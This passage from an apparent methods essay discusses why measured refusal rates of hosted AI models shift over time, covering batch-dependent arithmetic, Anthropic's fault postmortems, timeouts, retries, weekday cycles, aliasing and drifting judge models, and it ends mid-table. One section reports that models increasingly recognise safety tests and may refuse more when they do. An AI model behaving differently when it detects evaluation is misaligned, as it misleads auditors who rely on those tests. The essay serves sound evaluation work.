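One answer is a risky basis for a verdict on any single prompt. Larsen found that one answer matched the majority label of all twenty answers for 92.4% of prompts. Using three answers raised this to 95.0%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%.

The average over a whole list varies less than the result for a single prompt, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose 40 of 400 prompts each have an even chance of being refused in each wave. The standard deviation of the difference between two waves is √(2 × 40 × 0.25) ≈ 4.5 prompts, so 95% of differences would be smaller than about 2.2 percentage points.

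Repeating the prompts narrows this range only if the repeats run under different conditions. Ten repeats within a minute at temperature zero may all run in batches of similar size and return the same answer. If traffic follows a weekly cycle, batch sizes probably do too.

### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab also published a remedy, kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Software for long inputs, for example, may split a sum of 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250 under one load and a different number of pieces under another. The new kernels fix the piece size, so the same sum always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

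The remedy also worked on refusals. Kadadekar took 55 cases in which a label had changed and reran them on vLLM, a widely used serving program. With the standard settings, 22 labels changed again, but none did with vLLM's batch-invariant mode switched on. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 changes, but it cannot show how common such changes are, because Kadadekar chose cases whose labels had already changed.

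Batch-invariant kernels are slower than standard ones. In the original test, 1,000 requests to a small model took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another serving program, adopted the approach. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), ten ordinary requests were running when an eleventh arrived that needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch then had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why repeatable serving was largely confined to debugging and verification.

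Two tools from November 2026 considerably reduce the slowdown. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as standard serving. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance which one will run, and it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time in vLLM.

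An auditor who runs an open model can switch on batch-invariant kernels, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to do so. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even with these kernels, a different graphics processor or software version may give a different result.

### Serving changes that last for days

A lasting change in how a model is served affects many requests in the same way, so sending more prompts while it lasts only measures the altered service more precisely. The provider may store the weights at lower precision, move the model to other chips, send requests to the wrong servers or shorten the time the model spends reasoning. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on chips made by NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. Customers usually cannot see these changes.

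The best-documented cases come from *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), which Anthropic published after fixing faults. Claude Code is the company's programming tool.

| What went wrong | Dates | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August 2025, first fix on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
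| Wrong characters appeared in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (until 28 August) and Sonnet 4 |
| The most likely token sometimes dropped out | Late August to 4 September 2025 (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, possibly also some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |
| Default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
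| Older reasoning disappeared on every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
| A new prompt line limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code |

Because of the misrouting, an audit's result could have depended on when it was run. At the initial rate of 0.8%, about three requests in a 400-prompt audit would have gone to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that rate, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, about 64 of the 400 would have been misrouted. Anthropic did not publish refusal rates for the misrouted requests. If they had been 20 percentage points lower than normal, the audit's overall refusal rate would have fallen by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour.

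The misrouting rate also varied by access route. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so two auditors testing the same model on the same day through different platforms could have got different results. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so in an audit with long conversations, the fault would have affected some conversations from the first misrouted message onwards and left others untouched.

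The corrupted answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts, which an auditor can search for. But the episode lasted only 56.5 hours on Opus 4.1, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August, according to a status notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. A brief audit at a random time that month would have had about an 8% chance of falling within that period.

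Tokens first went missing because Google's compiler carried out some steps of the calculation in 16-bit numbers and others in 32-bit numbers. The steps could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, believing that it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed another bug, in a fast approximate search for the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. This happened only at certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

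A fault like this could be worse for a safety audit than ordinary rounding. Even if a model would refuse a clearly harmful request 99% of the time, losing the most likely token could remove the "I" or "Sorry" that starts the refusal and let the answer begin with "Sure". Because the bug depends on batch size, it also shows that load can affect quality without any decision by the provider. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

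Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on its live systems. In 2026, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems.

The 2026 changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. Claude Code sends the reasoning effort to the API as a setting with each request, so an auditor who called the API with a fixed effort would have seen no change on 4 March. An auditor who tested Claude Code at its default effort would have compared high effort before that date with medium effort after it. Reasoning disappeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an audit of single prompts could not have triggered the problem. The length limit lowered the score on one of Anthropic's evaluations by 3%, although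 the company had found no such drop in several weeks of testing before it shipped the change.

### How slow and failed calls move the score

An auditor's script usually stops waiting for an answer after a fixed time. Refusals tend to be short, while a full answer to a harmful request may run to a thousand words. A slow server can therefore cause the audit to lose more compliant answers than refusals.

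In the invented June audit, the system refused 340 prompts and answered 60. Suppose that the server was slow that day and that half of the 60 answers timed out. The refusal rate then depends on how the script treats the 30 missing answers:

| Treatment of the 30 timeouts | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 340 / 370 | 91.9% |
| Count them as refusals | 370 / 400 | 92.5% |
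| Count them as answers | 340 / 400 | 85.0% |

Excluding the timeouts or counting them as refusals would hide the entire drop from March's 92%. With a reasoning model, the bias could be in the opposite direction if the model thinks for a long time before refusing.

Slow service can also cut answers short. Some scripts read the text as it arrives and keep whatever they have when they reach a time limit. With a 30-second limit, a server that produces 60 tokens a second delivers 1,800 tokens, while one that produces 15 a second delivers 450. If the model opens with warnings and gives the harmful details later, the judge may see only the warnings and label the answer a refusal.

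Retrying a failed call is sensible when the failure is unrelated to the prompt. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed between 17:23 and 18:00 UTC on 16 June 2026, and that requests to Opus 4.8 kept failing at that rate until 19:20. An audit of Opus 4.8 during those two hours would have lost about 40 of 400 answers without retries, and about four with a single retry per failed call. Losing 40 answers at random would do little harm, widening the margin of error around a rate of 92% from 2.7 to 2.8 points. But if the failures had depended on the prompts, the 40 missing answers could have moved the rate by up to ten points.

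Retrying failed calls biases an audit when the error is itself a refusal, as when a safety filter returns an error code. Suppose a filter blocks a borderline prompt half the time, and the script tries up to four times until it receives some text. The audit will record an answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), although an ordinary user would be blocked on half of their attempts.

Retries also shift calls to a later time, when the load may be different. Facchini retried failed calls up to eight times and waited longer before each attempt. If the first wait is one second and the wait doubles each time, the eighth retry comes more than four minutes after the original call.

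Some software passes a request to another model instead of returning an error. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code sent flagged Fable 5 prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log event. An evaluator who read only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

### Clustered failures and a run at two speeds

Missing answers are most damaging when they are more common in one of the groups the audit compares. Facchini's audit asked models whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in name and university. In one set of 32,400 calls, Claude returned 162 replies that did not follow the required one-line format. The failure rate was 0.73% for founders with minority names and 0.27% for the others, and the failures also clustered by hour.

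Discarding the malformed replies would have removed a disproportionate number of answers about minority founders and graduates of less prestigious universities, as well as answers from late in the run. Facchini warns that this would have biased Claude's results upward. The study therefore applied one fixed rule to every malformed reply, taking the decision from the last valid line. Because so few replies had failed, this choice changed the estimated advantage of an elite university by at most 0.007 standard deviations. Discarding failed replies could distort a safety audit more if, for example, its judge often failed to return a valid label for long, explicit answers.

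Another Claude run, on 18 October 2026, sped up sharply partway through. The script worked through all 216 founder profiles 25 times. The first five rounds (1,080 calls) took 48 minutes, or about 23 calls a minute, and the other twenty (4,320 calls) took 18 minutes, or 240 calls a minute. Each round covered every profile, so the slow period could not have affected one group of founders more than another.

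The answers in this run also varied more than in a run on 14 September with the same prompts and sampling settings. When Claude judged the same profile repeatedly, the standard deviation of its investments was 65,000 euros, up from 38,000. A change in serving could explain both the speeds and the wider spread, but the speeds alone do not establish it, because a busy network or a rate limit can also slow a run down. Comparing the spread in the slow and fast rounds would help check this. If only one part of the run varied more than in September, a change in serving partway through would be more likely.

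A wider spread of this kind may not change the overall refusal rate, so an audit that runs each prompt only once could miss it.

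## Judging day-of-week and time-of-day effects

An audit run on a Tuesday afternoon probably shares the provider's servers with more customers than one run on a Sunday night. If server load affects a model's answers, two audits could produce different results solely because of the day or hour. The most detailed evidence for a daily or weekly cycle comes from repeated tests of a single physics question, and the effect is probably much smaller than the published estimate.

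### From working hours to answers

The usual explanation is that demand follows working hours, and heavy demand changes how the provider serves the model, which alters its answers.

There is good evidence that demand follows working hours. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests to hosted open models through AI Ping, a Chinese service that works with many providers. In the last quarter of 2025, requests rose during working hours and peaked at around 3 to 4 pm Beijing time, with higher peaks on weekdays. A provider with customers worldwide would probably have steadier demand through the day, because their afternoons fall at different times.

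The effect of demand on serving is only partly documented. Load changes the size of the batches in which a server processes requests, and it can slow replies. A provider could also save computing power at busy times by shortening prompts, sending requests to a lower-precision copy of the model or choosing tokens from a reduced vocabulary. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, suggest these measures as possible causes of a daily or weekly cycle in performance, but call this speculation.

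Anthropic wrote in its September 2025 postmortem that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". In a slightly earlier status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), it wrote that it never "intentionally" does so. The qualifier matters because load can affect quality by accident, as when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers that August. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's denial, and it covers only one company.

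Providers may also trade quality for speed at all hours. Anthropic said it removed older reasoning from idle Claude Code sessions in spring 2026 to make replies faster. InfoQ (2026) quoted a commenter who suspected the real aim was to cut costs. Either way, the change did not depend on how busy the service was.

Serving conditions can change answers, but batching changed few safety labels in Kadadekar's tests. Serving a lower-precision copy of the model might have a larger effect.

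Load could also create a weekday pattern in the refusal rate without changing any answers. High load slows replies, so more of them time out, and timeouts tend to remove more compliant answers than refusals.

### Three months of one physics question

Tschisgale and Wulff tested for a cycle directly. They chose a multiple-choice question from the German Physics Olympiad about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs. GPT-4o had solved it only some of the time in pilot tests. The model received 0.25 points for each of the four options it correctly selected or left out, so scores could range from 0 to 1.

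From 5 August to 31 October 2025, a script sent the question to the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 ten times every three hours. The prompt was always the same and the temperature was 1. A technical problem stopped the script for a day in early October, which left 693 time points and 6,930 answers.

The average score was 0.632. It showed no significant trend over the three months, and the weekly averages hardly differed. Scores were lowest on Monday, nearly as low on Tuesday and Sunday, and higher from Wednesday to Saturday. They were also higher between 06:00 and 18:00 German time than between 21:00 and 03:00. The best time slot was Wednesday at 09:00, and the worst was Tuesday at 03:00.

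The hours fit the load explanation fairly well. 09:00 in Germany is the middle of the night in North America, while 21:00 to 03:00 German time covers the American afternoon and early evening. The days of the week fit less well, because demand should be low on Sunday and high on Wednesday and Thursday, which would predict better scores on Sunday.

Tschisgale and Wulff then searched for regular cycles and found six that passed their test of significance:

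| Length of cycle | Cycles per day | Power | Tschisgale and Wulff's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.137 | 0.000251 | Weekly cycle |
| 5.5 days | 0.183 | 0.000210 | Part of the same weekly peak |
| 30.9 hours | 0.777 | 0.000224 | Daily cycle that varies over the week |
| 21.0 hours | 1.14 | 0.000271 | Daily cycle that varies over the week |
| 9.6 hours | 2.51 | 0.000229 | 12-hour component that varies over the week |
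| 8.6 hours | 2.79 | 0.000207 | 8-hour component that varies over the week |

By their calculation, the six cycles explain 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. Added together, the cycles move the score over a range of 0.139, about 14% of the full scale.

### How the spectral method works

Any series of evenly spaced measurements can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A Fourier analysis calculates the strength of each wave, called its power, in squared units like those of a variance. A real weekly cycle produces a peak in power near one cycle per seven days, but random noise also contains some power at every frequency.

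Tschisgale and Wulff divided their series into overlapping segments of 175 time points, about 22 days each, and averaged the power across segments. This makes the result steadier but less able to separate nearby frequencies. With segments of this length, the analysis can measure only frequencies spaced 8/175, or about 0.046, cycles per day apart. The closest cycle to seven days that it can measure is 7.3 days, and the next shorter one is 5.5 days.

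To decide which peaks were significant, they shuffled the order of the time points 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. Shuffling keeps the same scores but destroys any real cycle. A frequency counted as significant if its power in the real data was higher than in 95% of the shuffled series.

They did not find a peak at 24 hours, where a plain daily cycle would appear. They argue that the daily cycle changes over the week, which moves some of its power to frequencies on either side, called sidebands. Suppose the daily cycle is strong in midweek and weak at the weekend. With time t in days and m for how much its strength varies, the score then follows

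(1 + m cos(2πt/7)) × cos(2πt) = cos(2πt) + (m/2) cos(2π × 8t/7) + (m/2) cos(2π × 6t/7)

The last two terms are the sidebands. One has a frequency of 8/7 cycles per day and a period of 21 hours, and the other has a frequency of 6/7 cycles per day and a period of 28 hours. The peak at 21.0 hours matches the prediction. The peak at 30.9 hours is nearly two frequency steps away from the predicted 28 hours, and Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this gap to the blurring.

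The missing 24-hour peak is harder to explain. In the formula, the 24-hour wave has size 1 and each sideband has size m/2, so the sidebands are smaller unless m is above 2. When m is above 2, the daily pattern must reverse for part of the week, with mornings better than evenings on some days and worse on others. More generally, a daily cycle that only strengthens and weakens cannot have sidebands larger than its 24-hour peak. Noise could have hidden the peak, but a reversal would be odd if server load were the cause.

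### Checking the size of the effect

The calculations below do not appear in the paper, but they use only its published figures.

The analysis tested 88 frequencies, each at the 5% level. Even with no cycle in the data, about four (88 × 0.05 = 4.4) should pass by chance. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass about 28% of the time. They are not quite independent, because neighbouring frequencies share some power, so the peaks at 7.3 and 5.5 days may be a single chance fluctuation counted twice. Tschisgale and Wulff mention no correction for testing so many frequencies. A stricter test would record the highest peak at any frequency in each shuffled series, and accept a peak in the original series only if it was higher than 95% of those maximums.

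Sampling noise also explains nearly all of the variation in the averages. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.260²/10 = 0.00676 even if the model never changes. The observed variance was 0.0829² = 0.00687. The difference is 0.00011, which leaves about 2% of the variance for every kind of change over time, including all six cycles. (The share would be about 3% if the figure of 0.0829 includes the nine missing time points, which Tschisgale and Wulff filled in with the overall mean.)

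This estimate is uncertain because the observed variance has a standard error of about 5%. A true share of 10% would still fit the data, but 20% fits poorly, because the standard deviation of the averages should then have been about 0.091 instead of 0.083.

The 20.3% figure is so high partly because of how Tschisgale and Wulff calculated it. They added up the power at the six frequencies that passed (0.00139) and divided by the total variance. But some of the power at each frequency is noise, and a frequency can pass only if its power happens to be high. The weakest of the six had a power of 0.000207, or 3% of the total variance. Four chance peaks of that size would account for 12% of the variance, and six would account for 18%.

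The published figures are also inconsistent. A wave of amplitude A has a variance of A²/2, but the paper takes the square root of each power as the amplitude. Six waves with those amplitudes would have a combined variance of about 0.0007, which is 10% of the total rather than 20%. The swing of 0.139 depends on the same amplitudes, so it includes noise too.

The differences between time slots are no more convincing. Each of the 56 combinations of weekday and hour has about 125 answers, so its average has a standard error of about 0.023. The best and worst of 56 such averages would typically differ by about 0.11 by chance alone.

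The best evidence for a real cycle is where two of the peaks fall. The hypothesis predicted peaks at 7 days, 28 hours, 24 hours and 21 hours, and the frequencies closest to 7 days and 21 hours both passed. If Tschisgale and Wulff had tested only those four frequencies, two or more would have passed by chance 1.4% of the time.

The faster peaks add little support. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the 9.6-hour peak to a 12-hour component with sidebands at 10.6 and 9.2 hours. But weekly sidebands of a 12-hour component, at 2 ± 1/7 cycles per day, have periods of 12.9 and 11.2 hours, which are not close to 9.6. Their general formula also allows higher multiples of the weekly frequency, but the predicted peaks are then only about three frequency steps apart, so almost any peak would be near one of them.

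A small cycle is therefore possible, but these data do not support one that explains a fifth of the variance. Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data and code, so others can apply the stricter test. They acknowledge that they used one task, measured only every three hours, took only ten answers each time, and cannot show that load was the cause. They propose running the same test on other providers' models and on a locally hosted model, where a cycle caused by shared servers should weaken or disappear.

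Even the full published swing would have little effect on many safety audits. If 360 of the 400 prompts in the invented list are so flagrant that the system always refuses them, a swing of 14 percentage points in the refusal rate on the other 40 would move the overall rate by 40 × 0.14 / 400, or 1.4 points. The overall rate would move much more for a list made up mostly of borderline requests.

### Other tests of weekdays and hours

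Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (*Agents of Discovery*, 2026) ran a smaller test in August and September 2025. They built a team of AI agents to look for signs of new particles in simulated collider data. They ran the same task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend, to see whether the date mattered. Replies were faster at the weekend, which they attribute to lower load, but average scores stayed fairly stable.

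The test could have missed a moderate effect because Diefenbacher and colleagues usually made 16 runs per setup, the scores varied widely between runs, and the averages covered only successful runs. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday. The researchers regard these counts as normal fluctuation, which is reasonable. In their comparison of four prompts for the same model, 10 of 64 runs failed. At that rate, at least one of five days would have five or more failures about 38% of the time.

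A much larger dataset also shows little effect. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The benchmarks included tests of social bias and of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They analysed 50,173 timed calls, accounting for the question and the access route. The hour of day explained at most 0.11% of the variance in whether answers were correct for any system, and the weekday at most 0.04%.

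These percentages are not directly comparable with Tschisgale and Wulff's 20.3%, because they averaged ten answers, which removes most of the random variation. Their six cycles account for about 2% of the variance in single answers (0.00139/0.0676), still far more than Wang and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from the choice of questions. If some questions get easier at busy times and others harder, the effects cancel out in a large benchmark but not in a test of one question.

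Differences that matter to an audit can also account for only a small percentage of the variance. For a system that answers 85% of questions correctly, 0.04% of the variance corresponds to typical differences between days of the week of about 0.7 percentage points. Many of the benchmarks also took only a few days to run. The ChatGPT runs of one science benchmark, for example, took place on a Friday and a Saturday, so they provide no information about the other days.

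Daily monitoring needs many weeks of data to reveal a weekly cycle. *GardenBench* (2026) reports daily scores for a range of models from 17 to 31 August 2026. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were fairly stable, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro varied the most. That period contains three Mondays and two of each other day of the week, so a model's poor scores on both Sundays could easily be a coincidence.

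No study appears to have tested whether refusal rates vary by weekday or hour. The research above measured correct answers, and Wang and colleagues excluded refusals from their scores. Refusals may not follow the same pattern, since a safety filter may run on different servers from the model and have its own busy periods.

### How an eight-day schedule can create a trend

A weekly cycle can mislead an auditor even if it is small, because an unlucky schedule can make it look like a slow change. Suppose that a system's refusal rate is 92% every Wednesday, falls to about 88% at the weekend and then recovers, and that the provider never changes anything. An auditor tests the system every eight days, starting on a Wednesday. Each wave then falls one weekday later than the one before:

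| Day of the study | Weekday | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wednesday | 92.0% |
| 8 | Thursday | 91.2% |
| 16 | Friday | 89.6% |
| 24 | Saturday | 88.2% |
| 32 | Sunday | 88.2% |
| 40 | Monday | 89.6% |
| 48 | Tuesday | 91.2% |
| 56 | Wednesday | 92.0% |

After four waves, the auditor has seen the refusal rate fall every time, by 3.8 points in total, and might conclude that the provider is loosening its rules. After eight waves, the provider appears to have tightened them again. The seven-day cycle shows up in the audit results as a 56-day cycle.

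This effect is called aliasing. The apparent frequency is the difference between the cycle's frequency and the audits' frequency, here 1/7 − 1/8 = 1/56 cycles per day. An audit every six days would produce an apparent cycle of 42 days. Aliasing also affects daily cycles. If a script runs every 25 hours, each run starts an hour later in the day than the last, and the script takes 25 days to return to its original time, so a daily cycle looks like a 25-day one.

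To separate weekday effects from drift, the auditor needs data from different weekdays close together in time, which is one reason to sample whole weeks. Larger samples do not help, because they only make the estimate of each day's rate more precise. Fitting a straight line to the first four waves does not help either, and would show a steep and apparently reliable decline.

An audit run every 14 days always falls on the same weekday, so a stable weekly cycle cannot create a false trend. But the results describe only that weekday. If the audit in the table had always run on a Wednesday, every result would have been 92%, although the average over the week was 90%.

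An auditor cannot detect a cycle from only two waves, such as the hypothetical audits in March and June. If the first audit ran on a Wednesday and the second on a Saturday, this weekly pattern would produce a drop of 3.8 points, about half of the seven observed.

### Other things that follow the calendar

A real difference between weekdays may come from the date itself rather than from load, because some providers insert the current date into the system prompt, where the customer cannot see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the same questions with every date in 2024, changing nothing else. They had checked that none of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on maths problems.

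No date was good or bad for all models. Scores showed no consistent trend over the year, and a date that helped on one benchmark was no more likely than chance to help on another. The date therefore acts as noise that changes once a day. In a short audit, all prompts may share one date, and repeating them that day does not average out the effect.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API from 3 to 9 December 2025. At temperature zero, its scores varied by up to 4 percentage points from day to day, but two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. The inserted date is a likely cause, though in this test they could not rule out other daily changes on OpenAI's side. They did not test refusals.

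Providers' releases also tend to fall on working days. OpenAI released its chat-latest alias, and each of the three later updates to it, on a Wednesday or Thursday. An auditor who compares one Monday with the following Friday could easily mistake the effect of such an update for a day-of-week effect.

The timing of faults can also depend on the working week. All the dated deployments and fixes in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem fell between Monday and Friday. The misrouting got worse after a change on a Friday and peaked that Sunday, and engineers deployed the first fix the following Thursday. An audit that weekend would have found a worse service than one earlier in the week, even if fewer people were using it. If engineers often release changes late in the week and fewer work at weekends, such faults could make weekends look worse on average. One incident is not enough to show whether they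 do.

Time-of-day pricing can affect both demand and the audit. If a provider offers a discount at night, customers may move large jobs to those hours, so server load may no longer be lowest when the fewest people are using the chatbot. An auditor who relies on the discount will test the system only at night, when most of its users may be asleep.

If the auditor's judge is a hosted model, its labelling may also vary with the time of day or day of the week. When the judge labels answers as they arrive, a difference between Sunday and Tuesday could come from the judge rather than the audited system. Relabelling the stored answers from both days in a single session, in mixed order, would help distinguish between these causes.

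## Scheduling the audit and choosing controls

An auditor can choose when to send the calls, in what order, and what else to measure at the same time, but cannot stop a provider from changing its system. The auditor has to make most of these choices before the first wave, because control runs for a wave can't be collected months later.

### Freezing the prompts and the parser

The prompts, the settings and the code that reads the answers should be identical in both waves, including the spaces in the prompts. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tried one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several setups that a careful researcher might use. They varied the template that wraps each message, the numerical precision and the filtering of unusual characters, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt, it was 47%.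 This attack tunes its wording to the exact text the model receives, so ordinary prompts are probably less sensitive to such changes, but checking that the prompt file has not changed takes almost no effort.

The list should also stay complete. Beyer and colleagues found papers that tested as few as 40 prompts from a larger collection, often with little or no record of how the researchers chose them.

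Keeping the parsing code fixed between waves also preserves its mistakes. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes a protocol for asking a model the same question many times and counting the brands it recommends. An early version of the code for one dataset matched brand names even inside longer words, and found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. The corrected code found it in 437. An error like this may partly cancel out when two waves are compared, but not if the later answers are longer and produce more accidental matches. An auditor who finds such a bug should correct the code and rerun it on the stored answers from both waves.

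### Keeping the judge from drifting

Updating a judge model to its next version can change the scores more than most changes to the audited system would. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), language models reviewed the same research papers before and after a version change. The share of papers they accepted fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus and 53 for Gemini, while rerunning a test changed the verdict on at most five papers.

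An auditor cannot correct for a new version of a judge model by adding a standard number of points to its scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), only the judge's weights changed, from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. After the change, 59% of the research proposals that had been in the top 30% dropped out of that group, and the new judge gave 93% of all proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) covers five version changes in essay scoring. All five shifted the judge's severity, but by different amounts and in different directions, sometimes within one model family.

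A hosted judge can also change without a new version number. *QuantiBias* (2026) had two judges, Gemini and Claude, relabel 150 answers a day after the first scoring. Gemini's labels changed, although the researchers had changed nothing. Claude repeated its main yes-or-no decision on 95.3% of the answers and became the primary judge, but its seven changed labels all moved in the same direction.

The safest judge is therefore an open-weight model that the auditor downloads and runs on the same software each time. Whichever judge the auditor uses in June should also relabel the stored March answers in the same session, with the March and June answers mixed together. In the "new judge" history of the invented audit, the replacement would label 86% of March's answers as refusals instead of 92%. The drop to June's 85% would then be one point instead of seven.

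Relabelling a sample is cheaper than relabelling every old answer. *QuantiBias* drew samples of 150 old answers, relabelled them on the same day as the new ones, and weighted the results to represent the full set. Suppose an auditor relabels 75 of March's 368 refusals and all 32 other answers. If the new judge counts 70 of the 75 as refusals and none of the 32, the estimate for March is (368 × 70/75) / 400, or 86%. This estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so relabelling all 400 is usually worth the money.

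Relabelling shows how two judges differ, but the auditor needs human-labelled answers to tell which one is right. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, calls a fixed set of these "anchors". The current judge rescores them at regular intervals, and Li tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. Because the anchors are old answers, a change in the audited system cannot affect them, so only a change in the judge can change the gap.

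The method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs where Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and in 110 of the 120 runs where Li made the judge's prompt stricter. The stricter judge also lowered the scores of new answers, which could set off an alarm about the system before the judge had rescored enough anchors. An audit in waves can avoid this problem by scoring every anchor before labeling any new answers. Still, Li's rule can miss a real change in the system because it attributes the alarms to the judge alone when both go off close together.

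Anchors can also miss a judge's errors on new kinds of answer. A judge may be reliable on March's short refusals but poor on June's longer partial answers, so even a frozen judge can produce a false change when the system's style changes. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges label about 5.3 million answers, and the gap between them reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. They recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. In a repeated audit, people could check 100 from each wave without knowing which wave they came from. If the judge is wrong on 5 of 100, its true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%, so this check can reveal a broken judge but not a slightly biased one.

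### How a prompt list ages

A frozen list of prompts gradually loses value. If the prompts are public, they may enter the training data of later models, which can then do well on them without being safer in general. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave this kind of contamination as its reason for abandoning a popular coding benchmark.

Models can also recognise a test they have never seen. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that models have been "increasingly able to determine they are being tested", and this can distort measurements of their safety. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, and real traffic 5.4% of the time. The evaluations were mostly synthetic, such as coding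 tasks, so the figure for refusal prompts may be different, although a series of one-line requests for bomb instructions also looks unlike ordinary use. In a separate post on its alignment blog, OpenAI wrote that this awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

A model that recognises a safety test will probably refuse more often, which would make the service look safer in June than it is. This risk is greatest when the audit uses an alias or compares two model versions. The provider cannot train a pinned snapshot on the prompts after releasing it, but could still train a filter on them.

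An auditor can measure how much a prompt list has aged by randomly splitting a pool of prompts before the first wave. Suppose 500 prompts go into every wave and another 500 stay in reserve. In June the auditor sends the usual 500 and 250 from the reserve. The two groups should be about equally difficult, so if the system refuses 95% of the old prompts and 88% of the new ones, the old list has probably aged. Each reserve prompt can be used as a new prompt only once, since the provider may store it.

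More realistic prompts also help. OpenAI now replays real conversations with a new model before release, and GPT-5.2 labelled these conversations as tests only 5.1% of the time. Outside auditors cannot see OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When OpenAI tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations, its estimates of how often a model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But ordinary conversations contain few seriously harmful requests, so they can supplement a refusal list but not replace it.

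### Whole weeks or a short window

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data at least daily, and ideally hourly, for one or more full weeks. The evidence for a weekly cycle is weak, but the precaution takes little extra effort in an audit with many prompts. Spreading 500 prompts over the 168 hours of a week means sending about three an hour, and the total number of calls stays the same. The auditor should assign prompts to hours at random, so that the borderline ones don't cluster at the weekend. If each prompt keeps its weekday and hour in June, a stable weekly cycle cannot affect the comparison.

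Żatuchin advises the opposite, recommending short collection windows for audits that need stable conditions because a provider then has less time to change something partway through.

How long an audit wave should run depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how safe the service is for its users needs an average over the times when they use it, so whole weeks are better. A researcher comparing two attacks only needs to test both on the same system, so an hour may be enough. For a comparison of March with June, a short wave is risky because all of it could fall within a two-day fault, but a week-long wave is more likely to span a rule change and combine results from before and after it.

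Even in a short window, it can be hard to tell whether anything changed. Żatuchin tested this on a run that lasted 36 minutes on 15 February 2026. Three models had each answered five questions about Valentine's gifts ten times, which gave 150 answers. A regression showed about 8% fewer brands per answer in the second half of the run. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, depended on how the regression grouped the answers:

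| Test of the same 150 answers | p-value |
|---|---|
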